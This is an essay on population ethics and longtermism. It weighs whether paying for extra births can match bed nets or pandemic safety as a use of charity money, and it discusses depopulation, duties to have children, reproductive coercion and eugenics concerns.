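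These prices are rough, but even large errors in them matter less than the factor of ten million between a permanent rise in population and a head start. The first question to settle is therefore how long the effect of an extra birth lasts.

### When a rise in population lasts

Alexandrie and Eden ask what happens after a disaster. If a plague killed half the world's people but left farms and factories untouched, each survivor would have twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages would rise, as they seem to have done in Europe after the Black Death. Whether the population recovers depends on how the survivors respond.

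| What determines family size | How survivors respond | Does population recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | They have as many children as before | No |
| Scarce natural resources (the Malthusian model) | They are richer, so they have more children | Yes, fully |
| Income and the value of parents' time (the Barro-Becker model) | They can afford more children, but time away from work costs them more | Partly, or it falls further |

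The same reasoning works in reverse for added people. Under the Malthusian model, extra births crowd the land and later generations have fewer children, so the rise in population disappears. Under the model based on norms, the rise lasts as long as the norms do. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro-Becker model, a loss of less than about 13% of the population shrinks over time but never quite disappears, while a larger loss grows.

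Alexandrie and Eden also consider changes that affect people and capital in equal proportion. If a war destroyed half of each, wages would stay the same, so people would have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the population would remain half as large permanently. For a version that a donor could fund, they combine saving a life with bed nets, at about $5,000, with a $40,000 investment for the person saved, which is roughly the world's capital per head. If the increase is permanent, $100 spent this way leads to 275 billion more lives in expectation, over a thousand times as many as $100 spent on pandemic protection.

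Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme or trust the number. The number requires the Barro-Becker model to hold for as long as humanity exists, but the model describes how people with jobs and wages decide whether to have another baby. Their result does show that the usual case for putting extinction prevention first depends on the demographic claim that populations recover from anything short of extinction.

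The Malthusian model supports that claim but fits modern life badly, since fertility has fallen as people have become richer. The model could become relevant again if some group keeps having large families and most of its children stay in the group. That group would eventually outnumber everyone else and grow until it reached whatever limits remain. Evolution might have the same effect if people inherit a tendency to want more children.

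For example, if women in a group of a million people have five children each and 84% of the children stay in the group, it doubles every generation (5 ÷ 2.1 × 0.84 = 2) and passes 8 billion after 13 generations, or about 360 years. If the women have 2.5 children each, the same calculation gives 1, and the group does not grow.

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) think the lower figure is closer to what will happen. They write that high fertility used to mean six children per woman and now means 2.5. In the studies they cite, people whose parents had large families are only slightly more likely than others to have them. The argument about high-fertility groups also works in reverse, since a low-fertility culture can keep world population falling if it goes on attracting other people's children. Western societies have arguably attracted such children for generations.

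Neither outcome adds much to the value of a birth today. If a high-fertility group is going to fill the world anyway, extra births now only fill it sooner. If fertility stays below replacement, each extra birth leads to a few more people before the line dies out, as calculated in the first section. For the effect to last, fertility has to return to about replacement and stay there. Some future generation might also agree to fix the population at whatever size suited its members, and a larger population at that time could lead to a permanently larger one. These things could happen, but a donor who pays for births is relying on them.

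### Digital people

Even if the increase lasted for as long as people reproduced biologically, many longtermists expect that period to be only a small part of the future. They think people will eventually create digital people, which are minds that run on computers, for instance as detailed simulations of human brains. Anyone with enough computers could copy them, so their number would depend on computing power and not on how many babies were born in 2026. Some longtermists think digital people are more likely than not to be created within a thousand years.

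Even a small chance is important because the numbers are so large. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10¹³ stars and 10 billion biological humans around each, it could hold 10²³ people. If the stars powered computers instead, they could support about 10³⁸ simulated lives every century.

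Almost all the expected lives are therefore in futures where today's birth rate has no lasting effect. In MacAskill's illustration of an Earthbound future, 10 billion people are born every century for 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ in total. If extra births raise the population permanently only in a future like that, $100 spent at Flint's price adds about 6,000 lives in expectation. The estimate for pandemic protection, which also counts the larger futures, is over 30,000 times higher.

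Someone who thinks a simulated mind couldn't feel anything will reject the 10³⁸ figure. But biological settlers around other stars would lead to much the same result, because the number of habitable places would eventually limit their population, and by then no one could trace the effect of a baby bonus. A better objection is that this reasoning depends entirely on the most speculative futures. This is fair, but the case for a permanent rise in population also depends on the far future.

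### Safety before speed

Extra people could still help by bringing the settlement of space closer. Bostrom's paper starts with an estimate that, even counting only biological humans, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second's delay in settling the supercluster. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, since bringing settlement forward by a single second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

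Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should work on safety. The stars will last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the delay by only years or decades. If settlement would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would reduce its expected value by 1%, and so would an extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore says that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

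Some of the loss from delay is permanent, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate that each year of delay loses 2 × 10⁻⁸ per cent of the reachable universe. Counting only that loss, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth 50 million years of delay, so the ranking doesn't change. Ord also points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we may gain nothing from reaching each stage sooner if faster progress brings humanity's end forward as well.

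But the benefits of safety work may fade too. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that the measurable effects of other interventions die away within decades, and predicts the same for work on extinction. This could happen if the danger stays high. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out every century, it has about ten centuries left on average, so preventing extinction today would save about a thousand years of civilisation rather than a billion.

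With a future that short, $100 spent on pandemic safety saves only about 0.00002 lives in expectation, while $100 spent on nets saves about 0.02. Births at Flint's price are not the best use of money whether the future is short or vast. A donor who expects a short future should choose nets, and one who expects a vast future should probably choose pandemic safety.

### Growth and the risk of stagnation

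In Jones's model, population matters much less to economic growth over the next few decades than to the long-run growth rate. Jones breaks down the growth of American income per person, about 2% a year over roughly the past 60 years, as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education and skill per worker | 0.5 |
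| Better use of talent and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Without the contribution from population, incomes would have grown by 1.7% a year, rising over 50 years to 2.3 times their starting level instead of 2.7 times. A donor could make up for this loss in other ways, such as by funding more research. About 1% of Americans work in research, and that share could grow by 2% a year for 90 years before it reached 6%. A grant can also put an adult into a laboratory next year, while a baby born next year won't contribute much to research until about 2050.

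But the other sources of growth can't last forever, and Jones warns that growth could slow markedly when they run out. MacAskill takes this seriously, and in *What We Owe the Future* he puts the chance of economic stagnation this century at about 35%.

MacAskill thinks stagnation could be dangerous. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning coal and oil, with no good substitute, until they wrecked the climate or ran out of fuel. If progress stopped today, society might be able to engineer new diseases but not defend itself against them. People's values could also get worse if the economy stopped growing, since growth and tolerance have tended to go together.

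Effective altruists who disagree put the chance of stagnation at 5% to 20%. They expect fertility to recover, and they doubt that new ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Machines that do research would make stagnation even less likely. They add that a stagnant society could ban whatever technology threatened it, much as countries have refused to clone people. This last point is weak because countries lost almost nothing by refusing to clone people, whereas giving up coal in the 1920s would have meant losing a large part of the economy.

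Even a serious risk of stagnation doesn't make more births the best response. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Using a model based on this idea, Leopold Aschenbrenner found in 2020 that faster growth could reduce the total risk of a catastrophe. But in the same model, making decision-makers slightly more patient had about as much effect as a substantial increase in growth. Donors can try to influence decision-makers or fund safety research directly, without waiting for more children to grow up and pay taxes.

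### Depopulation as a long-term threat

Geruso and Spears wrote *With a Whimper* to persuade longtermists that falling population is itself a danger to the far future. MacAskill's book draws one small figure for every 10 billion future people, and it would take five million figures to show everyone who might live while Earth remains habitable. Geruso and Spears calculate that three figures would be enough if world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

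Their projections follow the United Nations until 2100 and then let every country move towards the same low rate.

| Long-run births per woman | Where this was normal in 2023 | Year when births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 |

The world had about 140 million births in 2022. Annual births were last as low as 10 million around 800 BC. In each of 27 countries with good records, women born in at least one year since 1950 have averaged fewer than 1.9 children, and the average for women born in later years has not risen above two. Geruso and Spears also cite demographers who give a 90% chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300.

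They name three ways in which this could prevent a good future. Fewer people would have fewer new ideas, as in Jones's model. A small economy might not be able to support the specialists who develop things like mRNA vaccines. It would also find it harder to pay for defences that cost the same however many people they protect. If an asteroid were approaching, for example, a 0.1% tax on the income of 10 billion people would raise as much as the entire income of 10 million people with the same average income.

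The argument that a larger population protects humanity from catastrophes is a good reason not to let the population fall a thousandfold, but a donor can't prevent that by adding a few thousand people. Even 1% more people could pay for only 1% more rockets. Extra people would also help after a nuclear war, since more of them might survive to rebuild, but refuges and foods that grow without sunlight would probably do the same for far less money. It's unclear whether a larger population would make pandemics more or less dangerous, because crowding helps disease spread but a larger population may also contain more people who are immune.

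The decline may also be less dangerous than the comparison with 800 BC suggests. *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), a reply to Geruso and Spears, points out that 10 million births a year would mean a population of around 560 million, because people now live so long. That is about the world's population in 1650, but these people would have inherited much better technology. At American fertility rates, the decline to that level would also take four centuries, so people would have time to anticipate it.

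Geruso and Spears don't expect the population to decline until only one couple is left. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) goes further and treats extinction as inevitable if people keep having fewer children for their own convenience. It compares births to a shared resource that everyone has an incentive to neglect. Karpf, on the other hand, complains in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that Geruso and Spears's later book dismisses the possibility that future generations will simply want more children.

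The record of 27 countries without a recovery is impressive, but it covers only a few decades. Even Japan, one of the longest cases, has had low fertility for only about 50 years. It seems rash to predict how many children people will want in 2400 from how many they wanted in 2020. But longtermists worry about asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are much less likely than depopulation to do harm in the next few centuries, so the uncertainty is no reason to ignore depopulation.

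Geruso and Spears give one argument that early action would be permanently valuable. People may always think the right population is about the one they are used to, in which case humanity could stop the decline but never reverse it. Stopping at 8 billion instead of 4 billion would then double the size of every later generation. But stopping the decline would take a lasting change in how many children people have. Nine extra babies in Flint wouldn't bring that about, and nobody knows what would. *Depopulation and longtermism*, an overview of the chapter's 2025 version, therefore calls for more research rather than a particular policy. A donor convinced by Geruso and Spears would do better to fund demographers than to give money to parents.

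### What it costs to add a person

Premise 5 could still hold if additional births were cheap enough to bring about. One comparison on the EA Forum put the cost of saving a life with bed nets in Nigeria at about $3,100 and the cost of one more birth through subsidies at about $300,000. At those prices, a birth would have to be worth nearly 100 saved lives for subsidies to match bed nets.

The newer figures in the first section, $5,500 and $107,000, reduce this to about 20. The true gap in people added is probably even smaller, because parents who lose a small child often have another. Saving a child therefore adds less than one person to the population on average. If saving a child prevents a later birth half the time, nets add one person for about $11,000, which is still only about a tenth of the price in Flint.

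The $107,000 also makes the parents who receive it better off, and it is more a gift to families in Michigan than a way to increase births. An impartial donor who wanted to give cash to families would probably choose much poorer ones, for whom the same money would do more good.

A smaller bonus would reduce both total spending and the number of extra births, but would hardly change the cost of each one. According to Reason's *The Depopulation Bomb*, a 2025 review of *After the Spike*, the White House was considering a payment of $5,000 per baby. If births respond to money as they did in Flint, they would rise by 5%, and each extra birth would cost about $105,000.

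Countries with more generous family benefits don't have much higher birth rates. Geruso and Spears report that in 2019 the United States, Sweden and Denmark all had about 1.7 births per woman, while Norway had 1.53 and Finland 1.35. The four Nordic countries spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States does. Their birth rates might have been even lower without those benefits, so the comparison doesn't prove that money has no effect. But it makes it hard to believe that a modest bonus would bring a country's birth rate back to replacement level.

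Relaxing the child car seat rules, the example in the first section, could be far cheaper than a subsidy. One estimate from the Forum discussion is that the American rules prevent about 8,000 births a year. If each birth is worth as much as a life saved by nets for $5,500, relaxing the rules would be worth $44 million a year to a donor, before subtracting the harm to any children the seats would have protected. If a $10 million campaign had a 5% chance of changing the rules ten years earlier, it would lead to 4,000 more births in expectation, at $2,500 each, which is less than saving a life with nets costs.

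The example shows that the position depends on prices, although the 5% figure is invented and a donor could quickly run out of such rules. Someone who accepts the total view should welcome cheap ways to increase births, and some effective altruists have looked for them in poorer countries, where the same bonus would be worth more to parents.

Others do the opposite and support charities that provide contraception in countries such as Nigeria. They argue that parents with smaller families can spend more on each child's food and schooling. They also doubt that a child born to parents who did not want another would have a life good enough to count as a gain. On the total view, preventing these births is acceptable if the lives would have been bad or the benefits to everyone else are large enough, but the charities have to take account of the good lives they prevent.

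### Effects on animals

The calculations so far leave out side effects. The one people raise most often is climate change, but lower birth rates would take effect too late to help much. Geruso and Spears point out that the world needs to stop adding carbon to the air within the next few decades, before most of today's babies have children of their own.

The meat-eater problem is harder to dismiss. It is the objection that an extra person will eat animals from factory farms, whose suffering may outweigh the good in the person's life. If someone lives for 73 years and eats ten chickens a year, and a chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks, this diet requires about 84 years of chicken life. The person's birth then makes the world worse if a year of a chicken's life is at least 87% as bad as a year of the person's life is good.

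Many people would consider that far too much weight to give a chicken. But farmed fish and shrimp are smaller, so a person who eats them often could be responsible for many more years of animal life. The objection also applies to saving lives, but it counts more heavily against a birth in Michigan than against saving a child in the Congo, because the child in the Congo will probably eat much less meat.

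A common reply is that factory farming may last only another century or two, perhaps because meat grown from cells will replace it, while the benefits of a larger population will continue for much longer. People who think extra births are good but not the best use of resources can't easily use this reply, because they think the effects of those births also fade within a few centuries. The harm to farmed animals could then last for much of the time that the benefits do.

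Counting wild insects may reverse the answer. People turn wild land into fields and cities, which usually leaves fewer insects. If most insects experience more suffering than enjoyment, an extra person may prevent a huge amount of suffering. Since there are so many insects, this effect could be larger than the harm to chickens and the value of the person's own life combined.

Few parents would consider this a reason to have a baby. Even someone who accepted every step of the argument could find cheaper ways to reduce the number of insects. An extra person may not reduce it at all, because people also protect forests and return farmland to the wild. And insects' lives might be slightly good, in which case reducing their number would count against having children.

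*Longtermism animals and depopulation*, an essay that counts pleasure and suffering in animals as well as people, concludes that a fairly low and stable population would be best for both. Other effective altruists who count animals reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect a larger population to do more for animals in the far future. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the most numerous animals are the ones we understand least. A small change in our assumptions about how much insects can feel, or whether their lives are good or bad, can outweigh everything we know about an additional person's life.

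## The view that more people is good but nobody has a duty to have children

Most births depend on people's decisions to have children rather than on donors, so anyone who thinks that extra good lives improve the world may wonder whether they ought to have children themselves. Many effective altruists who accept the total view think that a happy child makes the world better but that nobody has to have one. They would disagree with *Utilitarianism* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, which takes longtermism to imply that our main goal should be to have as many descendants as possible, provided total wellbeing goes up.

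### From better to obligatory

A claim that one outcome is better than another only ranks the two. To derive a duty to bring about the better one, we need a further premise, such as premise 6 in the first section, that we ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value. Most people don't believe that premise. It would be better if you spent your holiday money on bed nets, but you may still go on holiday. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty.

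In 1982, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a rule for limiting duty. Under it, people may weigh their own interests *M* times as heavily as other people's, so they have a duty to help only if others would gain more than *M* times what they themselves would lose. The amounts of lifetime wellbeing in the table are invented.

| Act | Cost to you | Benefit to the other person | You may refuse if *M* is above |
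|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a drowning child out of a pond | 0.01 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Giving a stranger a kidney | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Having a child you don't want | 20 | 80 | 4 |

If *M* is 100, you have to rescue the child, but you may keep your kidney and stay childless. On these numbers, any value of *M* that lets you keep your kidney also lets you stay childless.

The rule protects people less as the benefits grow. If having the child would lead to a million good lives, you could refuse only if *M* were above 4 million. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that when enough is at stake, personal costs matter so little by comparison that we ought to do what is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects this claim, known as the Stakes Principle. He also thinks the non-identity problem gives us plausible grounds to deny that we must be obliged to bring about a far future because it is better.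 If we improve the future by changing who lives in it, nobody is better off than they would otherwise have been.

Someone who accepts the principle would still have to show that a single birth has such enormous stakes. The last section gave little reason to think it does, since the effects of an extra birth probably fade. A duty to prevent extinction is much easier to argue for than a duty to have a baby.

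### The kidney analogy

In *The No Duty → No Good Fallacy*, Chappell criticises a common argument in reproductive ethics that creating happy lives can't be good because, if it were, we would all have a duty to have as many children as possible, and we have no such duty. Chappell objects that, by the same reasoning, saving people on dialysis can't be good because we have no duty to give them our kidneys.

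According to Chappell, the argument leaves out the burden on the person who has to act. A potential kidney donor's interests matter as well as those of dialysis patients. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and afterwards the parents must either raise the child or give it up for adoption.

Chappell's kidney analogy shows that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that creating happy lives is good. A dialysis patient already exists and may die without a transplant. Someone who is neutral about adding people can agree with everything Chappell says about kidneys and still think that nobody loses anything when a couple stays childless.

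It's also doubtful that the burden of having children is the whole explanation. Suppose you could press a button to create a happy child, with loving parents ready to raise it and no burden on anyone. If only the burden freed us from a duty to create people, refusing to press the button would be as bad as walking past the drowning child, which few people would accept. A defender can say that we have less reason to create someone than to save someone, because refusing to create a person doesn't wrong anybody. This is plausible, but it means that we lack the duty partly because the person who would benefit won't exist unless we create them.

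Sperm donation is a real case that demands little of the donor. It takes a few visits to a clinic and may lead to several births, although an extra donor adds none if the clinic already has enough donors. Chappell suggests that people also have a prerogative over their own genetic material, which others can't easily override. That would explain why a man may refuse, regardless of how demanding donation is.

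Couples who would quite like another child are a harder case, because having one would require little sacrifice. Bernard Williams, a philosopher who criticised utilitarianism, objected to telling people that their deepest projects have already been counted and outweighed. The Prindle Institute (2021) applies this objection to people who are told they morally ought to conceive. On this view, a couple's plans are more than something to weigh against the child's wellbeing, so even a couple who would give up little is free to decide against another child.

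### Whether praise is a kind of pressure

One of Chappell's examples was a remark by the political theorist Alex McLaughlin that longtermism seems to involve "a moralism about procreative choice" that conflicts with feminist commitments. McLaughlin replied that the remark was not about a duty to have children. Moralism means making moral judgements where they are out of place. McLaughlin argued that if longtermists succeed in setting society's priorities, people will come to believe that having children is morally good, and that beliefs like this have helped to keep women subordinate.

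Chappell agreed that we should want people to see having children as morally good, as we see kidney donation, while leaving the decision entirely to them. People have often reacted badly to the idea that happy children make the world better, but Chappell thought this was no reason to deny it.

The MIT Press Reader's *Why Choosing to Have Children Is an Ethical Issue* gives a feminist reason to judge the decision morally. If we refuse to treat having children as a real choice with ethical importance, we treat it as women's biological destiny. Moral judgement is therefore sometimes appropriate here. But McLaughlin has a point about pressure. Relatives often ask people, mostly women, when they will have children, but don't ask when they will donate a kidney. Praising parents would therefore add to existing pressure in a way that praising kidney donors doesn't.

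### MacAskill's disclaimer

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that having children can be good for the world, because they grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and champion new ideas (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). He also argues that having children benefits the children themselves if their lives are good enough. But he treats having them as a personal choice, and he says governments shouldn't ban abortion or limit access to contraception. He doesn't plan to have children himself, according to Asparouhova, a writer on the culture of technology.

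Stephen Bush, a *Financial Times* journalist, found this evasive. He thought the book's arguments clearly implied that it was immoral for him and his partner to stay childless and "fritter away" their spare income. Yet after making the case for children, MacAskill says, in Bush's paraphrase, "now, of course I'm not saying that".

The arguments imply that Bush could do more good by having a happy child or by giving the spare income to charity, but they don't imply that he is acting immorally unless we add premise 6. MacAskill concludes that parenthood is one way to live a good life, along with giving to charity, helping the people around you and doing socially valuable work. This is consistent with his argument if he regards all of these as good options and none as compulsory.

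Bush is right that readers find this hard to believe. MacAskill's book asks them to take the interests of people millions of years from now very seriously, so a sudden appeal to personal choice can look like public relations. He would be easier to believe if he said openly that some choices are worse for the world but still permissible.

### Asking for money but not for children

Effective altruists ask people to do other demanding things. MacAskill helped to found Giving What We Can in 2009, and *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of his book, describes its pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to charity. Someone who earns $55,000 and gives $5,500 a year for bed nets saves about one life a year. This raises the question of why the movement should not also ask people to have children.

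*A Case for Voluntary Abortion Reduction*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, extends the question of duty to pregnancies that have already begun, about 73 million of which end in abortion each year. It argues that effective altruists should be more willing than anyone to accept a duty to carry a pregnancy to term, because they already believe they should make sacrifices for strangers and many of them also accept something close to the total view. They could let another family adopt the child. The post opposes compulsion but calls on the movement to suspend funding for charities that reduce births. Its author later admitted that some people wouldn't call this voluntary.

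One reply is that money does more good elsewhere. If raising a child costs a family $275,000, a figure chosen for illustration, the same money would save 50 lives through bed nets. A devoted donor might stay childless for this reason, and some effective altruists have argued on the same grounds that children aren't cost-effective. But the argument is too broad, because it suggests that nobody in the movement should have children. It also doesn't answer the post, since a woman who places her baby for adoption doesn't pay to raise it.

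A better reply is that the movement asks for a limited sacrifice. Giving away a tenth of a good income leaves most of a person's life as it was. Pregnancy changes a woman's body and may endanger her health, and parenthood takes up much of the following two decades. Effective altruists admire people who give a kidney to a stranger, but Giving What We Can doesn't ask its members to donate one. Effective altruists can consistently ask for money while leaving decisions about bodies and families to each person, as long as they also accept limits on how much money anyone has to give.

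People who recognise no such limits can't use this reply. If someone accepts the total view and thinks we must keep making sacrifices until the next one would harm us as much as it helped others, they have no principled reason to exempt pregnancy. They can only argue case by case that something else would do more good, or that the pregnancy would replace a later one.

### Helping people before creating them

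The philosopher Tina Rulli thinks effective altruists can reject pronatalism without denying that happy lives are good. In *Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists* (*Public Affairs Quarterly*, 2024), Rulli criticises MacAskill's argument that we should make sure the future has a very large population because future lives will probably be more good than bad. Rulli thinks the argument leaves out moral considerations that most people accept, chiefly the importance of preventing serious harm.

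Rulli explained the basic idea earlier, in *Conflicts Between Rescuing and Creating* (2015). A critical benefit prevents or reduces a harm, as a bed net does. A noncritical benefit makes someone's life better without sparing them any harm. Rulli grants that we can benefit people by creating them, but argues that this benefit is noncritical because nobody is harmed by never existing, and that we have stronger reason to provide critical benefits.

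Narveson holds that we have no reason to create happy people. Rulli instead bases priority on need, so her view doesn't favour all existing people over all possible people. It also covers people who will live centuries from now, since they will have critical needs too. We can protect them from a ruined climate without trying to increase their number.

Rulli admits that the priority may have a threshold. A headache medicine for millions of people might deserve funding before a cure for a fatal disease that affects very few. The threshold makes no difference at Flint's prices, where bed nets are already the better buy, but it matters a great deal for longtermism. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate in the last section, the $5,500 that saves one life with nets would save an expected 11 billion future lives if spent on pandemic protection. The pandemic work would therefore come first even if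 it took a billion new lives to outweigh one rescue. If there were no threshold, no number of new happy lives could outweigh a single rescue.

So Rulli's theory counts more clearly against paying for births than against preventing extinction. It also doesn't count against the instrumental case for more births, because if an extra child grows up to cure a disease, the cure is a critical benefit to the patients.

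Rulli also concludes that people who want to be parents could adopt a child who needs a family instead of creating a new child with new needs. A government short of workers has a similar choice between paying for births and admitting people who need somewhere to live. When a reader objected that this was too strict, Rulli replied that it was a priority among our reasons, not a stringent duty, and that a wish to experience pregnancy might be a weighty consideration.

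### Coercion

Many effective altruists also avoid pronatalism because of what governments have done to raise birth rates. Romania's communist government banned most abortions in 1966. Births almost doubled the following year, but fertility then fell again as couples found ways round the law. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

Thinking that more happy people would be good doesn't commit anyone to supporting such laws. But people can repeat an argument and leave out the disclaimers that came with it. The American anti-abortion group Students for Life (2023) published a guest post that welcomed an "emerging group of elite altruists" who think having children is good for humanity. The post used their worries about falling population to argue against the idea that we need abortion to prevent overpopulation. MacAskill opposes abortion bans, but he couldn't have stopped anyone from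 using his arguments in the same way.

Spears and Geruso consider depopulation a serious danger, but they argue against coercion in *After the Spike*. They use the kidney analogy themselves, saying that we can want more people to donate kidneys without letting the state take anyone's kidney.

In a 2024 talk published by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, the sociologist James Hughes defends a liberal pronatalism. He wants child allowances, long parental leave, and free childcare, healthcare and university. He regards reproductive freedom as essential to a flourishing life, especially for women. He admits that financial incentives have had only marginal effects so far, though he thinks no country has offered enough money yet. He doesn't expect them to bring fertility back to replacement level this century.

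Hughes also avoids the huge numbers that make the Stakes Principle worrying. He thinks we know so little about the distant future that we should give steadily less weight to later effects, reaching zero by 2100. He gives a benefit in 2035 about six times the weight of the same benefit in 2080 if he counts only people alive now, and about four times if he includes babies born later this century. A birth then gets no credit for trillions of descendants, so it can't easily outweigh a woman's freedom. Discounting the future this way also gives up most of the longtermist case for births. Even Hughes doesn't treat the freedom as absolute, since he allows that in a "lifeboat" situation a few survivors might have to have children.

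### The Collinses and the fear of co-option

Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple, are among the best-known pronatalists. They screen their embryos for disabilities and for traits linked to intelligence. They have said that if each of their descendants had at least eight children for 11 generations, their line would outnumber today's world population. The arithmetic is right, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. But if half of each generation had no children, the eleventh generation would have only about 8 million people.

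The couple worry that people who value things like gay rights and women's education have too few children, and they believe such values are partly genetic. Their pronatalism is therefore selective about who has children. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major effective altruist donor, collapsed in November 2022. Simone Collins wrote in a text message later that month that their faction was now "100X more likely" to become a dominant one in effective altruism.

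A member of the EA Forum posted this as a warning. The couple's organisation had received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on existential risk, and the member feared that well-funded pronatalists would use longtermist arguments to take over the movement. Others replied that the warning would make some opinions socially unacceptable without showing that they were wrong. The member answered that people could warn about flat-earthers wanting to take over without first refuting them. One critic pointed out that almost everyone already agrees about the shape of the Earth, whereas pronatalists disagree even among themselves. Another commenter strongly supported pronatalism but didn't share the couple's fears about Western civilisation.

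The warning was reasonable because a group that says it hopes to dominate a movement invites questions about its plans, whatever the merits of its views. But a text message and a grant are weak evidence of a takeover. When the Collinses made their case on the Forum, readers heavily downvoted it.

### Ranking people by their usefulness

One Forum commenter objected to adding a million people in the hope that one would be another Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat varieties helped prevent famine. On that reasoning, the other 999,999 seem to matter only as a means of getting a Borlaug. If people are worth creating for their talent, there may also be a case for discouraging the births of people who seem unlikely to have any. Genealogies of Modernity's *The (Newest) Population Problem* similarly finds an instrumental view of people in MacAskill's discussion of stagnation, though it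 notes that he also says adding a person is good in itself if that person is happy enough.

We can value what people do without ranking their worth. A town can need more surgeons without surgeons' lives mattering more than cleaners' lives. On the total view, the happiness of the other 999,999 people counts just as Borlaug's does. But a donor who adds each person's own happiness to the benefits that person is expected to bring others will still consider some births better investments.

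The bell curve from the second section makes the problem worse. If average ability rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points, the number of people with what is now one-in-a-million ability would rise by about 63%. Population growth alone would have to add another 5 billion people to produce as many. Anyone who mainly wants exceptional people therefore has more reason to change who is born than to increase the number of births. MacAskill's book mentions that cloned or genetically enhanced scientists with Einstein's research ability could make up for a smaller population.

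Schliesser argues that MacAskill's disclaimer doesn't rule out a government that leaves contraception and abortion alone but favours the children it expects to be most productive. He says most past population ethicists worried too much about the quality of other people's children, such as those of the poor, the Irish and the Jews. One reader of his post replied that environmental ethicists take an interest in other people's shopping, and this doesn't make their subject unhealthy. That is fair, but eugenics gives people a special reason to be suspicious of population ethics.

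Chappell accepts voluntary genetic selection and opposes coercion. He argues that if we would encourage parents to protect a future child from lead because it damages the brain, we should also encourage them to pursue the same benefit by genetic means. A commenter agreed with selecting against Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, but thought that selecting for intelligence meant judging the value of people's lives.

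Removing lead from homes and water avoids the dispute, because it raises ability without anyone choosing which children to create. It also benefits children who are already alive. The bell-curve calculation gives the same result whatever raises the average, so it doesn't support choosing embryos over removing lead.

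## Refusing to follow the argument to its end

The critics in the earlier sections each reject a premise. Other adherents don't accept the conclusion even though they can't name a premise they think is false.

### The train to crazy town

The phrase comes from *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was describing how the funder's staff disagreed about where the money should go.

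Near-termists funded work such as malaria prevention. Longtermists accepted Bostrom's argument about astronomical numbers of future people and concluded that they should put almost everything into reducing existential risk. Cotra compared the argument to a train going to crazy town. Near-termists got off before the stop where existential risk becomes the only thing that matters, while longtermists stayed on. The argument may lead to further conclusions beyond that one.

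Cotra was describing the near-termists' discomfort with dropping every other good cause because of one philosophical argument, not discussing birth rates. The near-termists still gave some weight to future people, since they were glad that eradicating malaria would also protect children not yet born. Cotra also thought the two groups had different strengths, with the longtermists trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be and the near-termists the best utilitarian economists.

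People stop following the argument at different points. The writer Sam Atis accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion, according to *Getting on a different train*, a 2022 EA Forum post by Peter McLaughlin (not the political theorist Alex McLaughlin quoted in the last section). McLaughlin doubts that anyone can stop partway so easily, because all the absurd results seem to follow from the same starting point, which is to weigh everyone's wellbeing impartially and add it up. Someone who accepts nine of these results and rejects the tenth can't point to a new premise behind the tenth. McLaughlin suggests that anyone who accepts the starting point may have to accept every result.

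### Alexander's refusal

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, doesn't want to start following such arguments at all. In his review of *What We Owe the Future* on Astral Codex Ten, he compares arguing with moral philosophers to being mugged. The philosopher jumps out of the bushes, gets you to agree that drowning kittens is worse than petting them, and then proves that you must either hand over your wallet or give everything of value in the world to geese.

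Alexander calls the step-by-step argument for the Repugnant Conclusion a mugging. His version starts with World A, where 5 billion people are as happy as anyone can be, and ends with a world of a trillion people who barely prefer living to dying. Every step seems right to him, even though the final world seems terrible.

If he had to give a theory, Alexander would say that it is always bad to create someone whose life is below zero, and neutral to slightly bad to create someone whose life is good but below average. This implies that very poor people do something slightly wrong by having children. Alexander is not troubled by this because he thinks the parents' joy more than makes up for the slight wrong.

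The theory can lead back to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that adding a person at 50 to a world with an average of 80 counts as a loss of 0.01, and adding a person at −10 counts as a loss of 10. Creating 1,001 people with good lives is then worse than creating one person with a miserable life. Counting the good lives as exactly neutral avoids this, but Broome's objections to neutrality then apply again.

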